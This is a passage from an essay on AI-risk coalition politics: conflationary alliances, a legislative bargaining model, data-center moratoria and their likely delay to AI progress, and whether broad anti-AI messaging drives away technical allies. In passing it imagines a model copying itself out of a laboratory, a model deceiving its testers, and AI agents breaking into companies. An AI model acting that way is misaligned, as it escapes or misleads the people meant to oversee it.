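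Nearly all of them could still agree that consciousness is valuable, because each took the word to mean something they valued. Critch calls a group held together this way a conflationary alliance. It is larger than any alliance around one precise meaning could be, but it lasts only while the meanings stay mixed up. Members therefore tend to resist clear definitions, sometimes deliberately and sometimes out of habit. Critch took few notes and reports the answers from memory. His interviews are decent evidence that people mean different things by consciousness, but much weaker evidence that the confusion holds an alliance together.

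Critch suggests in passing that "safety" may be another such word, and campaigners against AI use several that look similar.

| Word | What an existential-risk campaigner may mean | What another member may mean | What would satisfy only the other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety" | Humans can keep control of advanced AI | Chatbots don't encourage children to hurt themselves | Age checks and content filters |
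| "Pause" | Nobody trains more capable frontier models | Nobody builds more data centers here | A state moratorium, with training continuing elsewhere |
| "Stop AI" | Nobody builds superintelligence | AI stays out of schools, studios or offices | A ban on chatbots in classrooms |

New York's one-year moratorium on data centers shows that "pause" can mean very different things. NY Renews, a coalition of nearly 400 environmental justice, labor and community groups, supported it as a sensible step while the state works out how to regulate "toxic facilities", and wants safeguards for air, water and land. Many of these groups could be satisfied if the pause ended with good rules on pollution, but a PauseAI member would still be waiting for someone to show that superintelligence can be controlled.

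Coalition members can openly disagree about their reasons and still make the same demand. The groups that fought the federal moratorium on state AI laws advertised ten different reasons, but they all understood that they were asking senators to delete the same provision. A simple test of whether members agree on a demand is to write down a definition of its key term and see who leaves. If nobody does, they already meant the same thing by it. Drafting a bill usually forces this test, but the Sanders bill postpones it by leaving "safe and effective" for a later Congress to interpret.

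Some people who work on existential risk have a deeper objection to relying on this kind of agreement. They favor radical policies, such as negotiating an international pause with China or banning private individuals from owning more than a handful of advanced chips. They argue that such policies are politically realistic only if the people who must support them understand that companies are trying to build superintelligence, that nobody has a reliable way to control its motives, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to stop alone. Audiences tend to imagine a better chatbot. On this view, talking about present-day harms mostly takes time away from correcting that impression.

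The objection is too strong as a general rule, since voters often support drastic measures they understand poorly. It is more convincing for a pause that has to last. Someone who supports a pause because of electricity prices has no reason to keep supporting it once electricity is cheap, or to object if officials quietly drop the inspections. Perhaps most voters could manage with a rough idea if the officials who write and enforce the policy had an accurate one. But *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 leading policymakers have never seriously discussed catastrophic risk with anyone. That is one author's guess, but if it is roughly right, the officials need persuading too.

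### A bargaining example

A coalition can lose a demand even if every member understands it perfectly. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a legislature of 100, and four blocs each want something different:

- 9 legislators want a limit on frontier training.
- 18 want rules on children's chatbots.
- 16 want payments for workers displaced by AI.
- 14 want protection from higher electricity bills.

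The other 43 oppose all four items. Each bloc will vote for any bill that includes its own item, whatever else is in it. The sponsors start with the training limit and add the other items one at a time.

| What the bill contains | Votes in favor |
|---|---|
| Training limit | 9 |
| Training limit and chatbot rules | 27 |
| Those two and payments to workers | 43 |
| All four items | 57 |
| All except the training limit, if its backers still vote yes | 57 |
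| All except the training limit, if its backers vote no | 48 |

With all four items, the bill has enough votes to pass. Then industry lobbyists tell the sponsors that they will fight the training limit much harder than the rest. The sponsors ask the limit's nine backers how they would vote without it. The nine also have constituents who worry about their children and their electricity bills, so they admit that they would still vote yes. The sponsors delete the limit to remove their strongest opponent, and they keep all 57 votes.

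The limit lost because its supporters were willing to vote for the rest without it, not because their bloc was the smallest. The 18 legislators who want chatbot rules could lose their item the same way if they were willing to do that too.

Now suppose the nine can credibly promise to vote no unless the limit stays. The bill would get only 48 votes without them, so the sponsors have to keep the limit, find three votes elsewhere or give up. If deleting the limit would win over four of the 43 opponents, the bill would have 52 votes and the threat would fail. More generally, let *R* be the votes from the other blocs, *X* the votes of the bloc that threatens to leave, and *m* the votes the sponsors gain by deleting its item. The threat can work only if

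*R* + *m* < 51 ≤ *R* + *X*.

The other blocs must also prefer a bill with the limit to no bill at all.

The nine may find it very hard to make the promise believable. A legislator who votes against protections for children because the bill lacks a training limit can expect a difficult reelection campaign. The campaign group behind her has a similar problem if many of its members joined over chatbots or jobs, because they will be unhappy if it kills a bill they wanted. A group with a broader membership may influence more votes, but its threats to withhold them are less credible. A group whose members all joined for one demand is smaller and can more easily reject a bill that omits it. But it also has to be willing to carry out the threat, and if it does, nobody gets anything and its former partners may not work with it again.

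### When is nothing lost?

A supporter of broad coalitions could argue that the same table shows no loss. The training limit had only nine votes by itself, so it was never going to become law, and its backers ended up with chatbot rules, payments to workers and lower electricity bills. Transformer suggests that in real politics, populism may be the only way for existential risk to get "a look-in at all". There is some evidence that the topic is absent from wider debates on AI. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that fewer than 1% of the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI explicitly mention existential risk, and only one mentions "takeover".

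This reply holds if the demand had no realistic route of its own, if the compromise doesn't make the demand harder to win later, and if campaigners had no better use for their time. The second condition is easy to overlook. A bill without the training limit could stop states from passing their own limits. Even if it didn't, legislators might feel they had dealt with AI and move on, and some of the anger that could have supported a training limit would be gone.

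The first condition probably holds now for an AI pause in the US Congress. It doesn't hold for audits, transparency and incident reports, which state legislatures and Congress had already taken up without a mass movement. Leicht told ChinaTalk that good safety measures need only an "almost technocratic" awareness among policymakers, and that cyberattacks by AI were already frightening senior officials, reportedly including the treasury secretary. If he is right, a safety group that trades away audits for a coalition gives up something it might have won without one.

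## Would the most popular demands reduce catastrophic risk?

A coalition that gives up a limit on frontier training and wins a data-center moratorium has made a bad trade only if the moratorium does less to prevent a catastrophe. For each popular demand, it helps to ask:

- Does it limit frontier training?
- Does it create powers that later safety rules could use, such as inspections or compulsory records?
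- Does the activity it restricts simply move somewhere else?
- Does it satisfy the public's wish for action, so that nothing more follows?

Data-center moratoriums need the closest look because campaigners have won some and the sponsors of the best-known one present it as an AI safety measure.

### What the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would do

Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. His Senate office's press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June (Ocasio-Cortez's House office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

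The bill would pause construction, which is not the same as pausing development. Nobody could start, continue or upgrade an AI data center. The U.S. Senate text defines one as a site for developing or running AI models at scale, or a site of more than 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI computing. The ban would last until Congress passed one or more laws ensuring that:

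- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers benefit from AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth with the public;
- any later data center leaves consumers' electricity bills and the environment unharmed, gets no subsidy, creates union jobs, and goes ahead only if the affected communities can approve or reject it.

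One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, so a bill that dealt only with water and electricity would leave it in place. But Congress can repeal the moratorium, so a later majority could lift it without meeting any of the conditions. Nobody knows how to meet the condition to "prevent job displacement", if that phrase means what it appears to mean.

Existing data centers could keep training models. The text doesn't define "upgrading". If the word includes installing newer chips, the laboratories' American computing power would stay close to its level on the day the law passed, and the limit would restrict training more each year. If it doesn't, the laboratories could replace old chips with much better ones in the same buildings. The approval rule has a bigger gap because it applies only to products before release, not to models that companies use internally.

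The bill would create some powers that a real pause would need. The Department of Energy would report every quarter on each AI data center's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and jobs, and could use subpoenas and inspections to check the information. The reports wouldn't have to cover which models companies train there or how large the training runs are, but the power to enter data centers and check their energy use would be a decent start toward enforcing a pause.

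Mother Jones (2026) contrasts Sanders's bill with other moratorium proposals, which mostly deal with environmental and local effects. Food & Water Watch advised Sanders's office on the moratorium, and its policy director said the focus on AI's wider dangers made sense to him. So an environmental group's favored policy acquired safety content, roughly the opposite of what people who fear dilution expect. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* criticizes the bill as "a progressive policy grab bag" and argues that tackling so many problems with one unwieldy solution makes progress on any of them less likely. One forecaster quoted by Understanding AI put the bill's chances at "less than zero".

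### New York's order and the bill behind it

New York has two moratoria, so accounts differ about who acted first. The legislature passed its moratorium first, but only the governor's has taken effect.

Both chambers of the New York legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June 2026 (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had told reporters in May that she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium", but on 14 July she issued one herself, as Executive Order No. 62 (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). As of 2 December, the legislature's bill had not yet reached her (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026). She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

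The order is weaker than the bill. It stops the state's environmental agency from issuing permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, while another agency reviews their environmental effects. The bill would cover data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) lists permanent rules in the bill that the order lacks, including separate electricity and water rates, payments for community benefits, prevailing wages and 90% renewable energy by 2040. The order also has more exemptions. But even the bill would not apply to projects already under construction, according to the National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*.

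Neither measure restricts what the computers are used for. Under these rules, a developer that paid for its own electricity, hired union labor and bought enough wind power could train any model it liked. New York also had very few data centers to stop, according to the headline of Izaguirre (2026), *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*.

### How many hours would a state ban buy?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that a state banning data centers for a year would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who reports the figure, says it assumes that companies build none of the blocked data centers anywhere else. He doesn't give Narayanan's working, but a simple formula shows what has to be true for the estimate to be right:

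*delay in hours* = 8,760 × *s* × *p* × (1 − *r*)

A year has 8,760 hours. Here, *s* is the state's share of the world's new AI computing power, and *r* is the share of blocked capacity that companies build elsewhere. The last variable, *p*, is how strongly computing is linked to progress. If *p* is 1, 1% less new computing means 1% less progress that year.

If no projects move elsewhere, a delay of 5 to 10 hours requires *s* × *p* to be between about 0.06% and 0.11%. New York's share could be much larger than that. Linklaters, a law firm, counted nearly 12 gigawatts of data-center requests in the state's grid queue in May 2026. Many projects in such queues never open, but if a tenth of this capacity did, spread over four years, New York would add 0.3 gigawatts a year. According to the New York State Senate release, data centers make up 4% of American electricity demand and are on track to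 triple their demand in three years, which is very roughly 13 gigawatts of new demand a year. New York would then account for about 2% of the national increase, and somewhat less of the world's. With *s* at 2% and *p* at 1, a one-year ban would cause a delay of about a week.

The inputs in this table are guesses, chosen to show which ones matter.

| One-year ban in | *s* | *p* | *r* | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
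| A state with few data centers | 0.2% | 0.5 | 0 | 9 hours |
| New York, if its queue starts to open | 2% | 0.5 | 0 | 3.7 days |
| The same, if companies protect training | 2% | 0.05 | 0 | 9 hours |
| The same, if most projects move | 2% | 0.5 | 90% | 9 hours |
| A leading data-center state | 15% | 0.5 | 0 | 27 days |
| The same, if most projects move | 15% | 0.5 | 90% | 2.7 days |
| The whole US, with half rebuilt abroad | 70% | 0.5 | 50% | 64 days |
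| The whole US, with nothing rebuilt abroad | 70% | 0.5 | 0 | 128 days |

So Narayanan's figure is plausible for a state with few data centers. For a larger state, it is plausible only if *p* is very low. It might be if Masley is right that restrictions on new data centers mostly affect deployment (running models for customers) rather than the training runs he worries about. A laboratory that is short of computing power can keep its next training run on schedule and make users wait longer or pay more. Masley thinks this is bad for safety, because the models keep improving while the public gets less chance to see what they can do.

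I would expect the truth to be less lopsided than that, since revenue from customers helps pay for training.

 But while demand is this high, scarcity could simply let companies charge more.

A local block could matter more than the formula suggests if it affected a data center campus used for frontier training. Masley notes that this training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, though he knows of no local block that has affected one.

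Whether projects move depends on what other places do. After a developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one about a hundred miles north, according to Understanding AI. The AI Now Institute studies the power of technology companies. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, and concludes that the ban should be federal. *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that bans in a few Democratic states hardly mattered because the projects would go to places like Texas. But in August 2026 the governor of Texas froze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state finished an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Each additional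 state that restricts data centers makes the earlier bans more effective, so adding up the hours for separate states understates the effect many of them could have together.

Under a national ban, companies could still build data centers abroad. OpenAI announced a gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates in 2025, and more could follow. The Sanders bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. Probably no country has such laws, so the export ban would cover allies as well as China. A defender of the bill said this clause includes the phrase "existential risks", but the phrase doesn't appear in the bill as introduced. Masley thinks anything short of a national moratorium with strong export controls is unlikely to slow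 AI progress much.

Even then, China could make more of its own chips, and researchers everywhere could find ways to train better models with the computers they have. Four months of delay for each year of the ban would help a lot if people used the time to work out how to control advanced AI, but otherwise it would mostly postpone the risk.

### Does a moratorium take the place of safety rules?

Masley imagines two candidates, one who wants heavy regulation of AI companies to avoid a catastrophe and one who wants to ban data centers. He worries that voters will see the ban as tougher. A politician who backs it has visibly done something about AI, so people may think a second AI bill, with rules for frontier models, is unnecessary. He says he doesn't know whether this will happen.

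Events in New York give his worry some support. Hochul put her order at the center of her reelection campaign, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). The trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her approach to the legislature's bill. Assemblyman Bill Conrad, who voted for the bill, told Buffalo Toronto Public Media that the order was partly meant "to appease people" and wondered why she didn't just sign the bill.

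Something similar may be happening in New Mexico. When Micaela Lara Cadena and three other Democratic legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues called it "dead on arrival". By December the governor-elect had promised one, and Lara Cadena was worried by how many politicians had changed their minds. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) quotes her accusing House leaders who had supported Project Jupiter, a huge campus for Oracle and OpenAI, of "co-opting those efforts to dilute them". Nathan Small, one of those who changed their minds, said he was responding to constituents' concerns about electricity and water.

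In both states, though, the danger is that a weak data-center measure replaces a strong one, whereas Masley claims that data-center measures replace rules for frontier models. There is little evidence for his claim. While promoting her moratorium, Hochul was creating an office that would focus first on large frontier AI developers, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. This is weak evidence against Masley's claim, because New York had passed its frontier transparency law the year before and so isn't a test of whether a state that starts with data centers goes on to regulate models.

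The order also doesn't seem to have satisfied people about data centers. In a September poll by Siena University, 63% of New York voters said they wouldn't want one near their part of the state even after the moratorium expires. But in an October Quinnipiac poll, only 2% of likely voters considered data centers the most important issue in the governor's race. If a large majority opposes data centers but few people vote on the issue, the public may be fairly easy to satisfy. The 2027 legislative sessions should offer a better test, since some states will have moratoria and others won't.

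### The best reply to Masley

The better case for moratoria rests on the bargaining power they give governments rather than on hours of delay. A data center developer who needs a permit has a reason to negotiate, and a government that has stopped issuing permits can ask for more. Hochul's administration suggests that data centers provide $1 million in local benefits for each megawatt, or $50 million for a 50-megawatt site. The same permit could in principle require the operator to rent computing power only to AI developers that submit to independent audits. Nobody in New York seems to be asking for that, and a court might find it too remote from the permit's purpose. A federal moratorium would be much more closely connected to AI safety. Understanding AI points out that the Sanders bill would give local opponents an immediate halt while giving advocates of AI safety, child welfare and labor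 rights leverage over what comes next. Companies that want to build again would have to help pass a law.

Moratoria also raise costs, because expensive chips lose value while they sit unused and investors may ask for a higher return if any project could be banned. Still, a large AI data center costs tens of millions of dollars per megawatt, including chips, so a payment of $1 million per megawatt won't change many plans. Masley infers that the big companies aren't very worried about local opposition, since they spend so little on countering it.

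Precedent may be the most important part of the reply. Before July 2026, no state had told the AI industry to stop building. Within a month Texas had imposed its own freeze, and by late October at least 15 other states were considering a ban or moratorium, according to WXXI News. In New Mexico, the idea went from "dead on arrival" to a promise by the next governor in about two months. These events should probably make people less confident that an AI pause is politically impossible, although an election and rising electricity prices helped.

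It is less clear that the precedent carries over to training. For generations, governments have refused permission for factories and power stations, but those refusals seldom led them to regulate what companies were designing. A governor can cite zoning, water and the grid to reject a building, but would need different laws, experts and arguments to stop a training run.

### Children, deepfakes, artists and jobs

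The other popular demands have concrete laws or bills too.

| Demand | Example | Limits frontier training? | Powers safety rules could use | Does activity move? | Could it satisfy the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State data-center moratorium | New York's order | Barely | Control of permits | Mostly, while other states are open | Yes, at least on data centers |
| National moratorium with export controls | Sanders bill | Yes | Inspections, subpoenas, chip controls | Much less | Less likely, as ending it properly requires more laws |
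| Child safety | New York's ban on chatbot toys | No | Few | Little | Quite possibly |
| Deepfake bans | Take It Down Act | No | Few | Makers of tools can move, large platforms can't easily | On this issue, perhaps |
| Consent and payment for artists | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Possibly, through data | Claims over training data | Training could go abroad | Among artists, perhaps |
| Job protections | Hawley–Warner bill | No | Reports from employers | Little | Unlikely, if layoffs continue |

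Hochul signed the five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots in November 2026, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). The ban does nothing to prevent the development of superintelligence. New York's law on AI companions is slightly more useful. It requires companies to direct users who talk about self-harm to mental health resources, and to enforce it properly, officials need some way to test whether a model behaves as its maker promised. An office that learned to do this could later test for more dangerous behavior if it had the staff and authority.

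The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove images within 48 hours of a complaint, which can help the victim of a deepfake. The same approach would be useless against an engineered pathogen or a model that had copied itself out of a laboratory, since most of the harm might come before anyone complained.

Of the popular demands, artists' demands bear most directly on frontier training. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for training AI on their copyrighted work or personal data without consent. Frontier models learn from enormous amounts of other people's writing, so a strict consent rule could make training in America much harder. A rule that only required payment would hinder it much less. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors equals about 0.2% of what the biggest cloud companies expected to invest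 in 2026. Most artists' groups want a fair deal rather than an end to training, and a developer could give them one and still build a dangerous model, trained entirely on licensed books.

Hawley and Mark Warner have a bill to track job losses caused by AI, but tracking losses wouldn't prevent them. Stronger protections might directly reduce one existential risk, gradual disempowerment, which depends on institutions no longer needing people. If the law required human drivers, nurses and judges, workers would keep some of their bargaining power however capable AI became. Union activists have already helped slow the adoption of autonomous vehicles in Boston. But such rules would do little about a hostile superintelligence. Many safety researchers worry more about the automation of AI research than of any other job, and unions haven't made protecting AI research jobs a priority.

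### Where a popular demand is also a safety demand

The most popular policy in the 2026 polls, independent safety standards for AI companies, was already a safety demand. Unions can support this kind of rule too. According to Understanding AI, SAG-AFTRA in 2024 endorsed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that was later vetoed.

Audits serve both parents and safety researchers only if the auditor looks for the harms that concern each group. Parents want to know how a chatbot talks to a distressed teenager, while safety researchers want to know whether a model can break into computers or hide what it is doing. These questions require different tests, but a law that gives outsiders access to models can cover both. Safety advocates would need the law to include models that companies use only internally, which parents have little reason to insist on.

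Liability rules could similarly address both current harms and catastrophic risk. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under product liability rules. Parents whose children were harmed by chatbots have an interest in that, and the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful in general. That threat works less well as the possible harm gets larger. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cost $20 trillion than one that would cost $1 trillion, and if the disaster caused human extinction, no one would be left to sue.

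An incident reporting law covers only what it defines as an incident. California's 2025 frontier law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which would not normally include one teenager's conversation with a chatbot. One agency could collect both kinds of report, but the legislature would have to define each kind separately.

Of the popular demands, whistleblower protection requires the least agreement about which AI harms are worst. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. A broad enough version would protect both an engineer who reveals that a model deceived its testers and a colleague who reveals that the company ignored warnings about harm to children.

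Data-center opponents and existential-risk campaigners could also both demand disclosure. Residents want to know how much power and water a site uses, and inspectors enforcing a pause would want to know where the big clusters of chips are and what is running on them. The quarterly reports in the Sanders bill already cover power and water use. Adding the number of chips and the size of the largest training run would give inspectors much of what they need, and states could ask for the same information when they issue permits.

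## Does a broad anti-AI message drive away technical allies?

Inspectors can't check a training run unless somebody who understands training tells them what to look for. Most of the people who understand it work in AI, and a campaign against AI in general is to some extent a campaign against their life's work. Some of them want limits on frontier AI anyway. These technical allies can help a campaign in several ways:

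- They can tell a legislator which audit would catch a dangerous model and which one a company could easily get around.
- Officials can write off a protester as someone who is afraid of technology, but they can't easily do that to the chief scientist of OpenAI.
- They know what happens inside the companies. The Hill describes a 2024 letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called themselves "among the few people" able to hold those companies accountable while governments did not. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from telling anyone else about their concerns.
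- Companies need them. Google's employees got the company to drop its contracts for Project Maven, and OpenAI's president backed out of a $25 million political donation amid protests by his own staff.

A broad message could put technical allies off in at least three ways. Protesters might treat them as villains. The coalition might oppose technology these allies think is valuable, such as self-driving cars or AI for medical research. Its members might also repeat factual claims that engineers know are false.

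### What more than 1,100 employees signed

The best evidence about what technical allies will support is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of AI companies published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On the first day 1,134 people signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Jacob Coxon, who had not yet resigned from Anthropic, also signed.

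The statement's argument is short:

1. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. Progress might then speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.
3. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time".
4. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone down together.

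The signers ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

This is far from opposition to AI. The first sentence expresses hope for "a dramatically better future", and the text doesn't mention jobs, children, artists or data centers. It also contains no call to slow down now. The government could grant the whole request without interrupting any training runs, whereas granting the October walkout's demand for a freeze would interrupt them.

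The signers also disagree with one another. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces 70 of their public comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, whose views would fit in well at a big-tent rally, lists risks to labor markets, democratic institutions and the environment, and asks for binding regulation now.

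Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That is probably true of most signers. But David Clyde, who works on the main stage of model training at OpenAI, said he was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

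The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, credits the letter's wording for the number of signatures. The letter uses "pace" rather than "pause", separates preparing for a slowdown from starting one, and doesn't spell out the threat of extinction, so people with different views of the danger could sign. But wording chosen to keep engineers can irritate the people who fear AI most. The same choices annoyed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies existential risk. He thinks the phrase "To realize AI's potential" presents AI as a good thing that needs a little care, when it could wipe people out.

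The statement's careful wording didn't fully protect its signers from being lumped in with other critics. Gold (2026) opens the CNN report *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* by claiming that they urged the government to slow AI development, which the statement does not do. According to thezvi, some hostile commentators equated signing with joining "the anti-datacenter crowd".

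### What do other AI researchers think?

Most employees of these companies did not sign. thezvi quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared launch-day signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
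| All of these | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The other 96% aren't necessarily against it. Some may not have seen the statement, and many of the employees counted do sales or office work. But the signers could easily be unrepresentative, so surveys of the wider field are worth checking.

The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. They asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose something slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 38% something faster. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 77% of Americans wanted companies to slow down or stop. That is a big gap, even though the questions differ and the researchers answered almost three years earlier, well before AI agents were breaking into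 companies.

Researchers who don't want to slow AI development may still worry about catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the experts agreed with both statements. Someone in that group might help design a safety test but refuse to join a protest that warns of extinction.

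The experts' answers varied widely by job. Asked whether the risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers each averaged above 3. A campaign that knows only safety researchers will overestimate how many technical people agree with it.

Researchers seem to object more to immediate legislation than to precautions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed researchers and the public about AI that might have conscious experiences. On a scale from −2 to 2, the public averaged 0.81 on whether governments should pass regulation now, while researchers averaged −0.09. But researchers averaged 0.79 on whether developers should put safeguards in place now, and −1.17 on whether governments should never regulate. Conscious AI is an unusual case, so these results may not apply to superintelligence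 or jobs. The literature review in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) finds broad support among AI experts for regulation and safety measures in general.

None of these surveys covers protest, and nobody seems to have asked AI researchers whether marches or data-center bans make them less willing to help. But the surveys suggest that the message "test it before release" would keep many more researchers as allies than "stop AI" would.

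### One technologist's objection

*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* shows how a broad campaign can look to someone who builds AI. The letter bears only the name "Andrew", but its author is almost certainly Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI and writes its regular letters. He also runs a fund that starts AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the subject.

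*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* compares opposition to AI with the campaign against nuclear power. Ng says that oil companies spent years spreading exaggerated fears about reactors, that countries then built fewer of them, and that millions of people died early from the air pollution that other energy sources caused. He thinks something similar could happen if exaggerated fears slow AI down. He also accuses businesses of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they made because they had hired too many people during the pandemic.

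Ng considers whether an opponent's position is consistent as well as whether it is right. A broad coalition will tend to seem inconsistent even if every member is sincere, because an outsider sees one campaign switching between arguments about extinction and arguments about electricity.

However, Ng rejects the extinction argument, is pleased that "our community beat it back", and supports a federal law that would override state limits on AI development. He is therefore not an ally whom the broad message drove away, and a campaign that demanded only a pause would have no better chance of recruiting him.

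### Water and the cost of false claims

Andy Masley is a better test case, because he fears advanced AI but still argues publicly against much of the data-center backlash. He objects, for example, to the claim that every chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water.

The claim is based on published estimates. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and the University of Texas at Arlington estimated that GPT-3 used about half a liter of water for every 10 to 50 responses, including water used by power stations. The next year, the Washington Post and one of the researchers estimated that GPT-4 used about a bottle of water to write a 100-word email. In August 2025, Google reported that, by its own measurement, the median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.26 milliliters, or about five drops. At that rate, about 1,900 prompts would use half a liter.

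Google benefits from reporting a low number. Its figure includes the water used to cool the data center but not the water used by power stations or in training the model, and a median is a poor guide to long tasks that run for hours. But even if the true figure for an ordinary prompt were ten times higher, a bottle of water would cover nearly 200 prompts.

National totals are also smaller than many protesters think. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers of all kinds directly consumed about 66 billion liters of water in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed roughly 12 times as much. Together that is about 0.2% of the water Americans take from rivers, lakes and aquifers. Much of what they take is returned, so data centers' share of the water Americans consume would be higher, though probably still below 1%. Companies have built many more data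 centers since 2023.

These totals don't settle a local dispute. In 2021 Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the water in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. A resident of Howell Township could reasonably ask where a new data center would get its water, and "Water For People, Not Data Centers" is a statement about priorities that no measurement can refute. But local stories can mislead too. Masley describes a very influential headline that led readers to think a data center's everyday water use had dried up people's taps, when the article was about its construction.

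His argument for correcting such claims is mainly about trust. People who worry about superintelligence ask the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction and that hardly anyone can check directly. Listeners therefore have to judge those people partly by the claims they can check. If the claim about water turns out to be false, listeners have less reason to believe the one about superintelligence.

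Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a campaign group is careful or careless with facts. She also thinks that a careful group would put the bottle claim on a leaflet 5% of the time, and a careless one 50% of the time. When she sees the leaflet, the probability that the group is careful should fall from 50% to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%.

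If the leaflet comes from one of the group's coalition partners, it is weaker evidence about the group, because careful groups can have careless partners. If 30% of careful groups and 50% of careless ones have a partner who makes the claim, her estimate that the group is careful falls only to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50), or about 38%. So a safety group loses much less from a partner's mistake than from its own, provided the engineer can tell the two groups apart.

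Many voters will never check the claim, and it might even persuade them. Technical people are the most likely to check, so false claims are especially damaging to a campaign that wants them as allies. Masley adds that weak arguments attract recruits who don't think very carefully, and that anyone who considers chatbots a useless waste of water will find it hard to believe they could become dangerously capable. The second point seems right about some critics of AI, but presumably not about people who oppose data centers because AI threatens their jobs.

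He says safety groups have mostly avoided the problem. He knows of none that promotes the false statistics, and nobody senior in the field has asked him to stop correcting them. But guilt by association bothers him. He began worrying about AI in 2016, and says he was dismayed when a panelist last year wondered whether effective altruists were "just hopping on the AI bandwagon".

### The attacks of April 2026

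Violence could drive away AI researchers much faster than a bad statistic would. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, according to Transformer. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people over a shooting at the house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect. Nobody was hurt in either attack, according to jasmi.news.

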